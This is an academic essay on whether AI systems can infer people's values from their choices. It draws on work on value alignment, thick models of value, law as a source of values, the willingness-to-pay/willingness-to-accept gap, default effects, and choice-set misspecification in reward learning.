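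She may think that neither option is better without thinking that they are equally good. If she thought they were equally good, an extra £100 a year in the second country would make her prefer to move, and it probably wouldn't. No utility function can describe her preferences, because it would have to give both options the same number, say 10, and give the second option plus £100 a higher number, which would mean that she preferred to move for the extra money. She still has to live in one of the countries, and whichever it is, a learner that assumes she has a complete ranking will infer a preference she doesn't have.

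This is a good argument against using a single number, but a learner could use several scores instead, as do some methods that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend. They even allow that a system could in principle infer values from decisions, though decisions alone might not provide enough information. The claim that no model of choice could ever reveal considered values is stronger, and it depends on cases like the walker who crosses the field against her better judgement.

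Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that developers misdescribe what they already do. Raters who compare two answers usually judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which they would enjoy more, so their choices are data about a standard. Even a rater who picks the polite answer only because her instructions require it gives good evidence of what the instructions mean.

This makes the raters' own preferences less important, and who wrote the instructions more important. At present the developer usually writes them, and is entitled to because it pays for the work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate its standards. For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good human assistant, who admits to being unsure what someone wants, doesn't pretend that hard choices are easy, and may refuse to help that person harm others.

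### Instructions, preferences, interests and values

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six things that an AI system could follow. A made-up case makes the distinctions easier to see. A farmhand's daughter asks an assistant for the quickest walk to the shop. The quickest way is over the common, which she may lawfully use but avoids to protect her father's job. The objections in the table come from Gabriel's paper.

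| What the assistant follows | Route it might suggest | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Her instructions | Straight over the common, through a bog | Taking people literally can give them what they asked for but didn't want |
| Her intentions | Over the common, avoiding the bog | She may intend something misinformed or harmful |
| Her revealed preferences | The lane she always takes | People choose things that harm them, want to control others, and adapt to hardship |
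| Her informed preferences | Perhaps still the lane, even once she knows her rights | A rational, well-informed person can still want to do harm |
| Her interests | Whichever is best for her life as a whole | What is good for her may be unfair to someone else |
| Values | Whichever it ought to suggest, by her own or her society's standards | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

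Better information wouldn't free her from the effects of rank. She could know the law of commons thoroughly and still sensibly stay out to protect her father's job. Someone who looked only at her informed preferences might conclude that nothing was wrong.

Gabriel favours values, partly because a set of principles can include the other targets. For example, a system might follow a person's directions unless this would harm someone else. Principles can also cover things such as justice and the natural world, which people may care about even when they gain nothing from them.

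Gabriel also argues that nobody can work out what people ought to do just by studying what they do, because they might be mistaken. This is right, but it doesn't favour reasons over choices, because people can also be mistaken in what they say they value. He accepts that in practice an AI system would have to follow beliefs about value. He therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles among people who disagree, instead of trying to identify the true moral theory. The case for asking people their reasons has to be that reasons are better evidence of what people believe is worth doing than choices are.

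### What a thick model of value records

Philosophers call words like "honest" and "kind" thick because they both describe and evaluate something, whereas a thin word like "better" only evaluates. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems and institutions should use "thick models of value". If someone puts her career before her relationships, her preference ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. A thick model would record her reasons and how they support each other, for instance that she values honesty because it makes trust possible.

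A thick model also restricts what can count as a value. Edelman and colleagues compare this restriction to grammar, which limits the form of a sentence but leaves people free to say what they like.

Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method Klingefjord and colleagues developed. A language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A preference ranking would record only whether each person wanted ChatGPT to recommend keeping the baby or having the abortion. A collection of written statements might contain slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

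The interviewer instead asked people what they would pay attention to in choosing a good response. Some at first wanted ChatGPT to tell the girl not to have an abortion, because of what the Bible says. On reflection, they said they would look for chances for her to consult trusted mentors with more life experience, and for ways to connect her choice with her own faith and conscience. These criteria apply to many other decisions, and someone who disagreed about abortion could accept them.

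Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in the same situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a graph showing the values people thought wisest. Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of a representative sample of Americans thought both the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

That is impressive for a question about abortion, but participants can find a process fair without holding the values it produces. A language model asked the questions, and participants may have accepted ideas they wouldn't have thought of themselves. Edelman and colleagues raise this worry about systems that collect values as plain text, and it seems to apply to these interviews too.

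The method also filters out slogans and anything that people value only as a means to something else. A devout participant might object that following the Bible is neither. She may value obedience to scripture for its own sake, and value consulting mentors only because it leads people back to scripture. If the interview replaced her answer about the Bible with one about mentors, the rule about an answer's form would have changed its content.

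Researchers could check by showing participants several real responses a month later and seeing whether they chose the ones that met their criteria. If participants didn't, they might have failed to live up to their values, or the interview might have misdescribed those values. Researchers couldn't tell which from the choices alone, so they would have to ask the participants. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

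### Doing what is appropriate

People may also act without consulting either their preferences or their considered values. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) model people as if they decide by answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this? On their theory, the brain answers these questions by completing a familiar pattern, much as a language model does. They don't claim that people consciously ask themselves the questions.

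The farmhand's daughter might reach the common, see the leading families out walking, and turn down the lane because that is what a farmhand's daughter does. She may never have compared the two routes. A learner could still fit a reward function to her behaviour, but that function would wrongly imply that she prefers the lane.

Leibo and colleagues accept that theories based on reward can explain all the same facts, and that incentives affect what people do. They prefer their own theory because it is simpler. A researcher doesn't have to invent a reward function for each study, and the theory explains where tastes come from. For example, someone who remembers many happy hours of Mongolian folk music decides that she is the kind of person who likes it, so she listens to more of it.

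The theory may not be simpler, since it assumes a network that already contains much social common sense. But its main lesson for interpreting behaviour doesn't depend on its being simpler. If both theories fit the daughter's walks equally well, the walks can't show whether she wants to take the lane or is only doing what people of her rank do. Watching her on a day when the village was empty might help, unless keeping off the common had become automatic.

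Appropriate behaviour isn't a reliable guide to considered values either. Leibo and colleagues cite research by Babcock and others on necessary but unrewarding tasks. Women were more likely than men to volunteer for these tasks, to be asked to do them, and to agree when asked. A learner that saw who took the minutes at meetings might conclude that women enjoy taking minutes. Leibo and colleagues also point out that some societies once thought slavery appropriate. An AI system that learned appropriate behaviour from such societies would also learn their social hierarchies.

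### Taking values from the law

Leibo and colleagues doubt that there is a hidden set of values on which everyone agrees. They ask instead how people who disagree live together, and their answer includes laws, courts and legislatures. In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) goes further and proposes the law as the main record of a society's values.

Under Nay's plan, an AI system would learn how to serve its user from contracts and from legal standards such as fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty and care that an investment adviser owes a client. It would learn what not to do to everybody else from public law. Statutes express values in general terms, and court decisions show how to apply them to particular cases. For example, a ban on using a phone while driving suggests that legislators thought preventing accidents was more important than the convenience of using a phone.

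Nay thinks law is better evidence of citizens' attitudes than polls, which cover only mainstream issues and depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Legislators have reason to judge public opinion carefully, because they can lose their jobs if they get it wrong. He also prefers law to ethical theory, because philosophers don't agree on a theory and, unlike courts and legislatures, have no accepted way to settle their disputes or update the result.

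This is a sensible way to teach a machine to get along with people. For instance, the self-driving car that stopped on the main road would do better if it took into account who had the right of way.

But the plan makes entitlements a source of values, when the original worry was that they distort the evidence of values. A system would learn from the law of trespass that society puts an owner's wish to keep people out above a walker's wish to cross. It couldn't tell from the text of the statute whether most citizens agree or whether landowners had the law passed when few other people could vote.

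Nay concedes much of this. He writes that law reflects "the path-dependent structure of political power" and that interest groups can influence legislation. He also wants researchers to consider whether public law expresses the views of historically marginalised people. This request is reasonable but hard to meet under his plan, because a researcher would need other evidence of what those people think, and would have to trust it more than the statutes, to discover that their views are missing from the statutes.

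He replies that the law, though imperfect, is the most legitimate record available of a society's values. Citizens can complain to their elected representatives and press for a change in the law, but they didn't elect the raters or the developers. This is a good answer to who should decide how AI systems behave. It is less convincing as an account of what people value, since someone who loses a vote can accept that the new law is binding and still think it wrong.

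The difference matters when the law itself is in question. Suppose a legislature asks an AI adviser whether to open private fields to walkers. If the adviser's values come from property law, it will tend to recommend keeping the law as it is. Nay wants people to remain in charge of making law, so he might not want a legislature to use the adviser in this way. But then the legislators need other evidence of what the public values.

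Entitlements can still be part of what people value on reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most people say they would enjoy an AI system that can generate copyrighted short stories. They suggest that copyright holders might nevertheless get a veto. One justification is respect for people's claims to own their work. Another is that everyone would favour a veto once they understood its costs and benefits. To rely on the second justification, we would need to know whether readers who can't afford the books would also endorse the veto. The fact that copyright is already law doesn't show that they would.

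### Who gives the reasons

Asking people for reasons doesn't remove the influence of law and rank, partly because people can be wrong about why they act. Surgeons have sometimes treated epilepsy by cutting the connection between the two halves of a patient's brain. Leibo and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave each half of such a patient's brain a different reason for the same action. When they asked the patient why he was doing it, he confidently gave a reason that fitted what the speaking half had seen, even if the other half had started the action.

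Few people have had this operation, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary explanations are invented. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that a reason can justify an action without having caused it. A walker who began keeping to the lane out of habit may sincerely come to think the birds are a good reason to stay there. But the farmhand's daughter might give an interviewer the same reason because it would be risky to say she is afraid of her father's employer.

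The result also depends on who is asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters don't notice certain kinds of insult, a system that weights all ratings equally will keep producing them. They suggest giving more weight to the people most directly affected, who often know more about the harm. This works well for insults but is harder to apply to the field. The owner would lose his solitude and the daughter would gain a walk, so each could claim to be the most affected, and whoever set the weights would partly decide the question before hearing any reasons.

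Rank also affects what people say in front of each other. If the village held a meeting about the field and the owner employed half the people in the room, some would probably keep quiet. Private interviews could help with that, but Leibo and colleagues also argue that communities have their own norms about what counts as a good argument. If the village took title deeds seriously and dismissed childhood memories of walking in the field, the owner would seem to have the better reasons even in private interviews.

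Even honest reflection may leave an adaptive preference in place. Jayamma, the brick carrier in Kerala who didn't protest about her lower pay, might say that this is simply how things are. Her reason would then come from the same circumstances as her silence. But an interviewer can question a reason, for example by telling her about a kiln where women earn as much as men and get promoted, and asking whether she still thinks the same.

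If she changed her mind, he would have learned something he could not have learned from any record of her working days. He might also have influenced her, since a poor woman may agree with an educated visitor out of politeness. It would be worth asking her again after he had gone, and seeing whether she took the better job if the kiln offered it.

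## Whether a person's valuation depends on who holds the right

Economists often measure how much something matters to a person by asking for a sum of money. Kennedy argued that this sum can depend on who already holds the legal right. Suppose a factory's noise disturbs the resident next door. She would pay at most £60 a week for quiet, but if she had a right to quiet, she would not give it up for less than £140 a week. Making noise is worth £100 a week to the factory, whoever holds the right.

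If a court lets the factory make noise, the noise continues because the resident won't pay the £100 or more needed to stop it. If the court gives her a right to quiet, the quiet continues because she would want more than £100 to give it up, and the factory won't offer that much. Neither ruling leads to a trade, even if bargaining costs nothing, and both outcomes are efficient. The Coase theorem excludes this case, as it does the workshop's fumes. An observer who inferred from the noise or the quiet which side valued the right more would mostly be repeating the court's ruling.

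Kennedy made this argument in 1981 and restated it in *law-and-economics from the perspective of critical legal studies* (1998), an entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law. He was criticising the idea that judges should choose legal rules by the Kaldor-Hicks test, under which a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. A judge applying the test can compare either what each side would pay for the right (offer prices, or willingness to pay) or what each would demand to give it up (asking prices, or willingness to accept). The factory wins by £100 to £60 on offer prices, but the resident wins by £140 to £100 on asking prices.

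The judge still has to make the choice if he awards damages. The factory will pay the resident and keep making noise if he sets damages at £60 a week, but it will stop if he sets them at £140.

Kennedy adds that when judges settle rules one at a time, the order can change the results. Suppose another neighbour suffers from both noise and smoke, and would give everything she can raise to stop either. She can raise £100,000 now, but £130,000 if one nuisance stops, because the bank will lend more against her house. The noise is worth £120,000 to the factory and the smoke £80,000. If a judge gives each right to the higher bidder and takes the noise first, he will let the factory keep making noise but stop the smoke. If he takes the smoke first, the neighbour wins that case, can then raise £130,000, and wins the noise case too.

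Hoffman and Spitzer, in *Willingness to Pay vs. Willingness to Accept* (1993), complain that Kennedy and his fellow critic Mark Kelman drew large conclusions from the gap between the two prices without looking closely at the economic evidence for it. The complaint is fair, because if the resident's two prices were £60 and £63, the ruling would make a difference for few factories. We need to know how large the gap usually is and what causes it.

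### Why people ask for more than they would pay

In 1975 the law professor Robert Ellickson asked his students how little they would take for their old torts casebook, with their own notes in the margins. He then asked what they would pay to get it back if they lost it and someone else became the owner. According to Hoffman and Spitzer, many students would pay only a dollar or two for a book they wouldn't sell for less than five or ten. Spitzer, who was in the class, suggested wealth effects as the explanation, but Ellickson replied that these were probably too small to explain the difference.

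Someone who owns a thing is richer than someone who has to buy it, and this can cause a gap between what the owner would demand for it and what the buyer would pay. The economist Robert Willig calculated in 1976 that this gap would usually be less than about 5%, but surveys have found much larger gaps for environmental goods. Zerbe (2023), in *The Assignment of Rights under Economic or Legal Uncertainty*, cites a finding that people would demand 19 times as much to give up a right to a day's saltwater fishing as they would pay to acquire one.

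Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that ordinary economic theory allows large gaps when money can't buy a good substitute. The resident's two prices can come from a single fixed ranking. Suppose she has £105 a week to spend, and we score her week by the number of pounds she has left, multiplied by 7/3 if her home is quiet. (She enjoys most of the things she buys at home, so noise spoils them.)

- Without a right to quiet, she scores 105. If she pays £60 for quiet, she has £45 left and scores 45 × 7/3 = 105, so £60 is the most she would pay.
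- With a right to quiet, she scores 105 × 7/3 = 245. To score 245 with noise, she would need £245, so she would demand an extra £140.

Now suppose she could get the same quiet by renting special windows for £20 a week. She would pay the factory no more than £20 to stop, and she would sell her right for anything above £20, because she could use the money to rent the windows. The gap between what she would pay and what she would accept disappears. Her income matters too. If she had £210 a week and no such windows, she would pay up to £120 for quiet, and the noise would stop whichever way the court ruled.

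Loss aversion offers a different explanation. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that losses count for more than equal gains. If the reference point is what the resident already has, gaining quiet might be worth £60 to her, and losing it might hurt as much as losing £140. Economists call the extra value people place on what they own the endowment effect. In this explanation, giving her the right changes how she ranks quiet against money, whereas in Hanemann's her ranking stays the same.

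The gap may also come from how researchers ask. People who are used to haggling may name a low price when they buy and a high one when they sell, even in an experiment where this can't help them. The resident might then have one valuation, perhaps £90, but understate it as a buyer and overstate it as a seller.

### Mugs, candy and lottery tickets

Coffee mugs are a useful test because they are cheap and have plenty of substitutes, so Hanemann's explanation predicts almost no gap for them, while loss aversion predicts a clear one. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) ran a series of experiments in which they gave mugs to a random half of the participants and let participants trade.

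In one experiment, 22 of the 44 students in a class at Cornell University received mugs at random. About half of the mugs should therefore have gone to students who valued them less than some of the students without one, which would lead to about 11 trades. The four rounds of trading produced only 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The typical owner wanted about $5.25 to sell a mug, while the typical buyer would pay less than $3.

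To check whether trading was too much trouble, Kahneman and colleagues also ran markets for tokens that each participant could exchange for a fixed amount of cash, which differed from person to person. The tokens traded about as often as predicted, so the students could use the market well enough when they knew exactly what an item was worth to them.

Another experiment used a form that listed prices from $0 to $9.50. Owners marked whether they would sell at each price, and non-owners marked whether they would buy. The experimenter then drew a price at random and carried out the trades people had chosen at that price. Nobody could gain by exaggerating. An owner who would take $5 but claimed to want $7 might miss a sale at $6, and wouldn't get a better price at any other draw. The median selling price was still $5.75, and the median buying price was $2.25.

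As Franciosi and colleagues (1996) point out, this experiment didn't control for wealth, because owners got their mugs free and buyers had to use their own money. But Kahneman and colleagues also ran a version with a third group, choosers, who could take home either a mug or a sum of money. Choosers are as rich as owners, since both leave with a mug or cash, and differ only in not already having the mug. The median owner wanted $7.12 and the median chooser wanted $3.12, while the median buyer would pay $2.87. Wealth therefore explains very little of the gap between owners and buyers. Loss aversion could explain most of it, and so could a habit of asking for more when selling.

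Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The Willingness to Pay-Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions*, tested whether participants had misunderstood the task. Earlier researchers had used some safeguards against misunderstanding but had not agreed on which were necessary. Plott and Zeiler combined them all. They used a procedure that rewarded honest answers, explained why it did so, gave participants paid practice and kept their answers anonymous. Under these conditions, they found no gap between what participants would pay for a mug and what they would accept to give one up.

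Isoni, Loomes and Sugden replied in a paper that repeats this title and adds the subtitle *A reassessment*. They confirmed no gap for mugs under these procedures, but they found a significant and persistent gap for lotteries, both in new experiments and in data that Plott and Zeiler had collected but not published in their article. People who have learned to report a valuation truthfully should be able to do so for a lottery as well as a mug, so misunderstanding of the procedure can't easily explain both results.

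Plott and Zeiler answered in 2011 that their study had been about ordinary goods such as mugs and candy bars, where a researcher can make the gap appear or disappear by changing the procedure. Even this claim is now in doubt, because Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, tried to repeat the original result and describe their attempt as a failed replication.

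Some direct evidence also supports Hanemann's explanation. Curran (1997), in *The Endowment Effect*, cites experiments in which Jason Shogren and colleagues compared goods that have close substitutes, such as candy bars, with a reduction in the risk of illness from contaminated food. With practice, the gap closed for the candy but not for the health risk. Quiet at home is probably more like health than candy, so the resident could have two very different prices even if nobody showed an endowment effect for mugs.

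These studies compare averages. Jonathan Chapman and colleagues looked at individuals instead in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think* (2017). If each person has a single valuation and adds a bit when selling, people who would pay a lot for something should also demand a lot to give it up. But in a representative sample of American adults, the amounts people would pay for a lottery ticket and accept for one were slightly negatively correlated. In earlier experiments with students, the correlation was only about 0.15 to 0.2, where 1 would mean the two amounts rose and fell together perfectly.

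Chapman and colleagues found that each person's answers were fairly stable over time, so random error isn't a good explanation. They also found that people who were more averse to losses on other measures didn't have larger gaps, which is hard to reconcile with prospect theory. But lottery tickets are unusual because everyone who holds one has the same chance of the same prize. People may therefore not differ much in how much they want one, and the differences in their answers may mostly reflect how they approach buying and selling. People probably differ much more in how badly they want quiet.

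The experiments give good evidence that the gap exists in many settings, but they don't support a general rule for its size. A researcher who knew only that the resident would pay £60 couldn't multiply that by a fixed number to find out what she would accept.

### Nuisance disputes after judgment

Real disputes between neighbours provide another kind of evidence. If each side's valuation stayed the same whoever held the right, and bargaining were easy, the losing side would buy the right whenever a court gave it to the side that valued it less. In *The Empirical Accuracy and Judicial Use of the Coase Theorem (Vel Non)*, Farnsworth describes his 1999 study of 20 American nuisance cases that went to judgment. He asked the lawyers on both sides whether the parties had bargained afterwards, and whether they would have bargained if the court had ruled the other way.

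The parties did not bargain in any of the 20 cases, and none of the lawyers thought they would have bargained after the opposite ruling. The lawyers said the parties hated each other or refused to treat their rights as something to sell.

The use of the land matched the ruling in every case, which fits Kennedy's example. But Farnsworth accepts that the sample was small and that the lawyers were guessing about events that never happened. The courts might also have given every right to the side that valued it more. And people who settle early may be more willing to bargain than people who fight a neighbour to the end of a lawsuit.

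The study is weaker evidence about valuations, because when nobody names a price, we can't tell whether the least the winner would have accepted was more than the most the loser would have paid. The resident might have accepted £90 from a stranger but refused to open a letter from the factory.

Hostility doesn't always stop people from bargaining. Shmueli (2015), in *Post-Judgment Bargaining with a Conversation with the Honorable Professor Guido Calabresi*, describes Jewish husbands who refuse to grant their wives a religious divorce. Religious family law gives the wife no remedy, so she sues her husband for damages in a civil court. If she wins, she can offer to give up the money in return for the divorce. Shmueli cites a study showing that such bargains happen, even though the spouses may dislike each other at least as much as any pair of neighbours do.

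One likely reason for the difference is that these wives gave up money to get something they badly wanted. In the nuisance cases, the winner would have had to put a price on a home or a way of life, and the loser would have had to pay for something he thought was already his. According to Shmueli, the lawyers in Farnsworth's study said their clients saw such a payment as a bribe. Farnsworth compares it to paying noisy people in a cinema to be quiet, which would seem to admit they had a right to make noise.

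This suggests that what people think they are entitled to may matter more than what a court has said. A resident who loses her case may still believe she is entitled to quiet, and refuse to offer even the £60 it is worth to her. Ellickson similarly found that ranchers and farmers in Shasta County, California, settled disputes over stray cattle by their own norms of neighbourliness rather than bargaining from the legal rule. An analyst who relied on the law there would have had the wrong reference point for both sides.

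Farnsworth also describes a case without any lawsuit or old quarrel. An Illinois programme offered $500 when an unemployed person found a job and kept it for four months. For each person, it chose at random whether the worker or the employer would receive the money. In theory the choice of recipient shouldn't matter, because a worker could offer to pass the $500 on to an employer who hired him, and an employer could offer it as a bonus. John Donohue found that people were far more likely to claim the money when it belonged to the worker.

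The worker may have valued the $500 just as much in both groups. He might have been embarrassed to mention the scheme in an interview, or worried that it would make him look desperate. So an entitlement can change the outcome without changing anybody's valuation, and a study of outcomes alone can't show whether valuations changed.

### Defaults

Defaults on insurance forms give a clearer comparison, because people can change the outcome by ticking a box, without negotiating. Around 1990, New Jersey and Pennsylvania both let drivers choose between a full right to sue after a car accident and a limited right with a lower premium. New Jersey drivers got the limited right unless they chose to pay more for the full one, while Pennsylvania drivers got the full right unless they chose to give it up to save money.

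Eric Johnson and colleagues reported in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (1993) that about 20% of New Jersey drivers bought the full right to sue, while about 75% of Pennsylvania drivers kept it. The two states differ in other ways, including the price of insurance, but the researchers also gave people a hypothetical version of the choice. In that version, 23% chose the full right when the limited right was the default, compared with 53% when the full right was the default.

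The second comparison is fairer, and its gap of 30 percentage points is still large. For almost a third of the people in it, the choice seems to have depended on which right they started with. Some may have been reluctant to give up a right they already held. As with organ donation, others may have taken the default as advice or had no settled opinion. An insurer that used its Pennsylvania records to estimate how much people value the right to sue would overestimate demand for it in New Jersey.

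Retirement saving shows that some of these effects fade. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically but let them leave at any time. Among those hired under the new rule, 86% took part, compared with 49% of similar employees who had joined shortly before and had to sign up. Many of the automatically enrolled employees also kept the contribution rate and investment fund the company had picked.

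In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, the economist Taha Choukhmane found that people who have to sign up for a retirement plan themselves start saving later than those enrolled automatically, but largely catch up over the following years. Automatic enrolment therefore affects how much people save over a lifetime much less than it affects how many are saving soon after they start a job. The effect lasts longer for people with low incomes.

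Choukhmane can explain this with a model in which changing the default takes time and trouble worth about $250 to a person. That can be enough to keep a young worker from joining a pension plan worth many thousands of dollars, because she can save more later and so loses little by waiting a year. In her first year she appears not to want to save, although she may have the same long-term plans as a colleague whose employer enrolled him on his first day.

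So an employee's contribution after several years is much better evidence of what she wants than her contribution in the first few months. A driver's choice about the right to sue doesn't become much better evidence over time, because she may renew her policy for 20 years without thinking about it, and once she has an accident it is too late to buy the full right.

### Which price should count

Someone deciding whether a factory may make noise has to choose before economists agree on what causes the gap between what people would pay for a good and what they would accept to give it up. Researchers who value environmental goods have usually asked what people would pay. *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept for Public Goods*, a study of wetlands in northern Quebec, says that they do this even when existing rights would make willingness to accept the more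 appropriate measure. It argues that large gaps have discouraged researchers from asking what people would accept, and that poorly designed questions may have caused part of those gaps.

Zerbe proposes measuring gains by willingness to pay and losses by willingness to accept, starting from people's legal rights. If the resident has a right to quiet, noise would cost her £140 and benefit the factory by £100, so the quiet should continue. If the factory instead has a right to make noise, quiet would benefit her by only £60 and still cost the factory £100, so the noise should continue.

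Where the law is unclear, Zerbe weights the two prices by P, the extent to which a person regards the right as already hers:

value = P × willingness to accept + (1 − P) × willingness to pay.

For the resident this is 140P + 60(1 − P), or 60 + 80P. The factory's value is always £100 because its two prices are the same. She should therefore get the right if P is more than one half. In Zerbe's example, one party values a newly discovered redwood forest for its beauty and would pay 200 for it but demand 1,000 to give it up. A timber company would pay or accept 500. If both have an equal claim, the forest is worth 600 to the first party and should go to it, even though the company could outbid it in an auction.

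The formula accounts for the loss people feel when they give up something they regard as theirs. But it also makes the valuation depend on the right that a court is supposed to be deciding. If the resident's neighbours have always put up with noise, she may think she has little claim to quiet, and the formula will value it at close to £60 for her. For someone who has always had quiet, it will give a value of nearly £140.

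Zerbe considers how a cost-benefit analyst would judge slavery. If slavery is illegal, the analyst asks whether would-be slave owners would pay enough to persuade everyone else to accept it. If it is legal, the analyst asks whether its opponents would pay enough to get the owners to give it up. Whether the enslaved people's own valuations count at all also depends on which law the analyst starts from. Zerbe concludes that the analysis relies entirely on the legal starting point and can't settle the question. We therefore can't use his rule to judge whether that starting point was right.

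As Curran explains, the legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp would instead give rights initially to whoever would demand the most to give them up. Hovenkamp argues that what people will pay rises with income, while what they will accept doesn't systematically do so. A judge who compares offers will therefore tend to favour the rich more than a judge who compares asking prices would.

This is hard to put into practice. Sales don't show what a buyer would demand once she owned the thing, or what someone who never sells would accept. Hovenkamp suggests that psychologists and sociologists could find out with surveys and interviews, but Curran doubts they could do it accurately. If the resident knew that the court would award the right to whoever named the higher asking price, she might say £1,000.

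William Fischel, another economist Curran discusses, defends market prices on practical grounds. He thinks that if a government taking land for a road had to pay owners whatever they would demand, roads could become too expensive to build, and that taxpayers are attached to their money too. He argues that the writers of American constitutions understood this and chose market value as fair compensation. That may be a good reason to pay market value, but it is not a reason to treat market value as the owner's own valuation.

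In *Are Property and Contract Efficient?* (1980), Kennedy and Frank Michelman report a more basic objection. It holds that offers and asking prices are the only known way to compare one person's gain with another's loss, but are unsatisfactory because they hide how changes in the distribution of wealth affect people's welfare. Using asking prices instead of offers doesn't solve this problem, because £140 still matters more to some people than to others.

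Hoffman and Spitzer conclude that the gap may seriously limit cost-benefit analysis, but that nobody can say how seriously without knowing what causes it. This seems right, because each cause calls for a different response. If the resident is bluffing out of habit, a better questionnaire would reveal her real price. If she is loss-averse, an official might want to know how long she would miss the quiet before counting the full £140. If quiet has no substitute, both prices are accurate answers to different questions, and further measurement cannot settle which one the judge should ask.

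### How to test for a single valuation

A researcher could test whether the resident's ranking depends on who holds the right by offering the same two outcomes from different starting points. The outcomes could be quiet with £105 a week to spend and noise with £205.

Suppose a person has quiet and £105, and is offered £100 to put up with noise. She would demand £140, so she refuses. Some months later, she is given the noise and £205, and can buy quiet for £100. If she has the fixed ranking in Hanemann's explanation, she will buy it, because quiet with £105 scores 245 and noise with £205 scores only 205. If she is loss-averse and gaining quiet is worth only £60 to her, she will keep the money and the noise. In that case, her choice between the same two outcomes depends on which one she started with.

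In Kahneman and colleagues' mug experiment, the typical owner kept her mug when offered $5, while the typical chooser, who didn't own a mug, took the money. We should expect this pattern if ownership changes how people rank the mug and the money. But different people played the two roles, and Plott and Zeiler's results leave some doubt about whether either group was reporting what it wanted.

The evidence for a single ranking would be strongest if the same people, after careful training, made the same choice whether or not they started with the right, and did so for things like quiet or clean air that money can't easily replace. The people who would pay the most for quiet should also demand the most to give it up. If people could then trade freely, and those without the right had been given enough money to make up for not holding it, the quiet should end up with the same people however the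 researcher first assigned it.

A resident who passes this test can still have two prices for quiet. On Hanemann's account, she has one ranking throughout, yet would pay only £60 for quiet when she has £105 and demand £140 to give it up. She would have a single price only if she had a close substitute for quiet, or enough money that gaining or losing £100 didn't change how much she would pay for it.

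## Whether a learner can tell an unwanted option from an unavailable one

A researcher can find out how the resident ranks quiet against money by offering her a choice between them. A learner that works from records can't do this, so when nobody in the records took an option, it has to infer whether people didn't want it or couldn't have it.

Suppose jobs A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 to each of 100 workers. The law bars them from A, the job they want most. In the exponential model of choice, people usually take the best option open to them. At these values, about 73 will take B and 27 will take C.

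A learner that assumes all three jobs were open will look for the values that make these choices most probable. It will correctly estimate the gap between B and C as ln(73/27), or about 1, because in this model the odds of choosing B over C depend only on the values of those two jobs. But its estimate for A will be badly wrong. Any finite value for A implies some chance that a worker would take it, and nobody did. Lowering the value always improves the fit, so the estimate heads towards minus infinity.

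Adding workers makes the error worse. If A were worth −5, there would be an 83% chance that none of 100 workers took it, so data from 100 workers couldn't rule out −5. With 10,000 workers, that chance falls to about one in 70 million, and the learner's estimate will be much lower. Programmers often bias a learner toward moderate values, which would keep the estimate finite, but it would still be far below 2.

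A learner that knows about the law avoids this mistake, but it can't infer A's value from the records. When A is excluded from the choice set, its value doesn't appear in the formula, so 2, −5 and 200 fit the records equally well.

The error is harder to notice when the law bars only some people. Suppose another 100 workers have the same preferences but are allowed to take A. About 67 of them take A, 24 take B and 9 take C. If a learner pools all 200 workers, the totals are 67 in A, 97 in B and 36 in C. It infers that B is worth about 0.4 more than A, although A is worth 1 more than B. If the law bars women and the learner studies each sex separately without knowing this, it will infer that men strongly prefer job A and women strongly dislike it.

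### Getting the choice set wrong

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study what happens when a learner is wrong about the options a person had. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw a cheaper packet with more peanuts will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

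They simulated a robot that learns from a person's routes across a grid with patches of lava, then plans its own route. They sorted the robot's mistakes by whether its list of options was too short, too long or both, and by whether the best option on either list had been open to the person. The table gives the average regret, which is how much worse the robot did, by the person's true values, than it would have with the correct list. A negative number means the mistake helped.

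| Robot's list of options | Was the best option open to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Includes some the person didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Includes some the person didn't have | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

The job example belongs in the fourth row, because the learner's list includes A, the best job, which wasn't open. The last row is much worse, as a change to the example shows. Suppose the law bars a worker from A and B, and she takes C because her only alternative is having no wage. The learner's list includes A, B and C but omits having no wage. The learner therefore infers from her choice that she likes C best of the three, when she likes it least. If it then helps her look for work, it will steer her towards C. Hale's worker who owns nothing is in much the same position, since an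 observer who forgets that he would otherwise go hungry will think he must like the factory.

A few extreme cases produced much of the 2.06 average. The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so the robot often did just as well with the wrong list. Freedman and colleagues drew most of the lists at random, so we can't tell from their figures how much harm a real law would do. In one test they gave the person a more natural limitation. She considered only routes that ended at the goal, so she never thought of one that avoided the lava altogether, and this led to a regret of 0.67.

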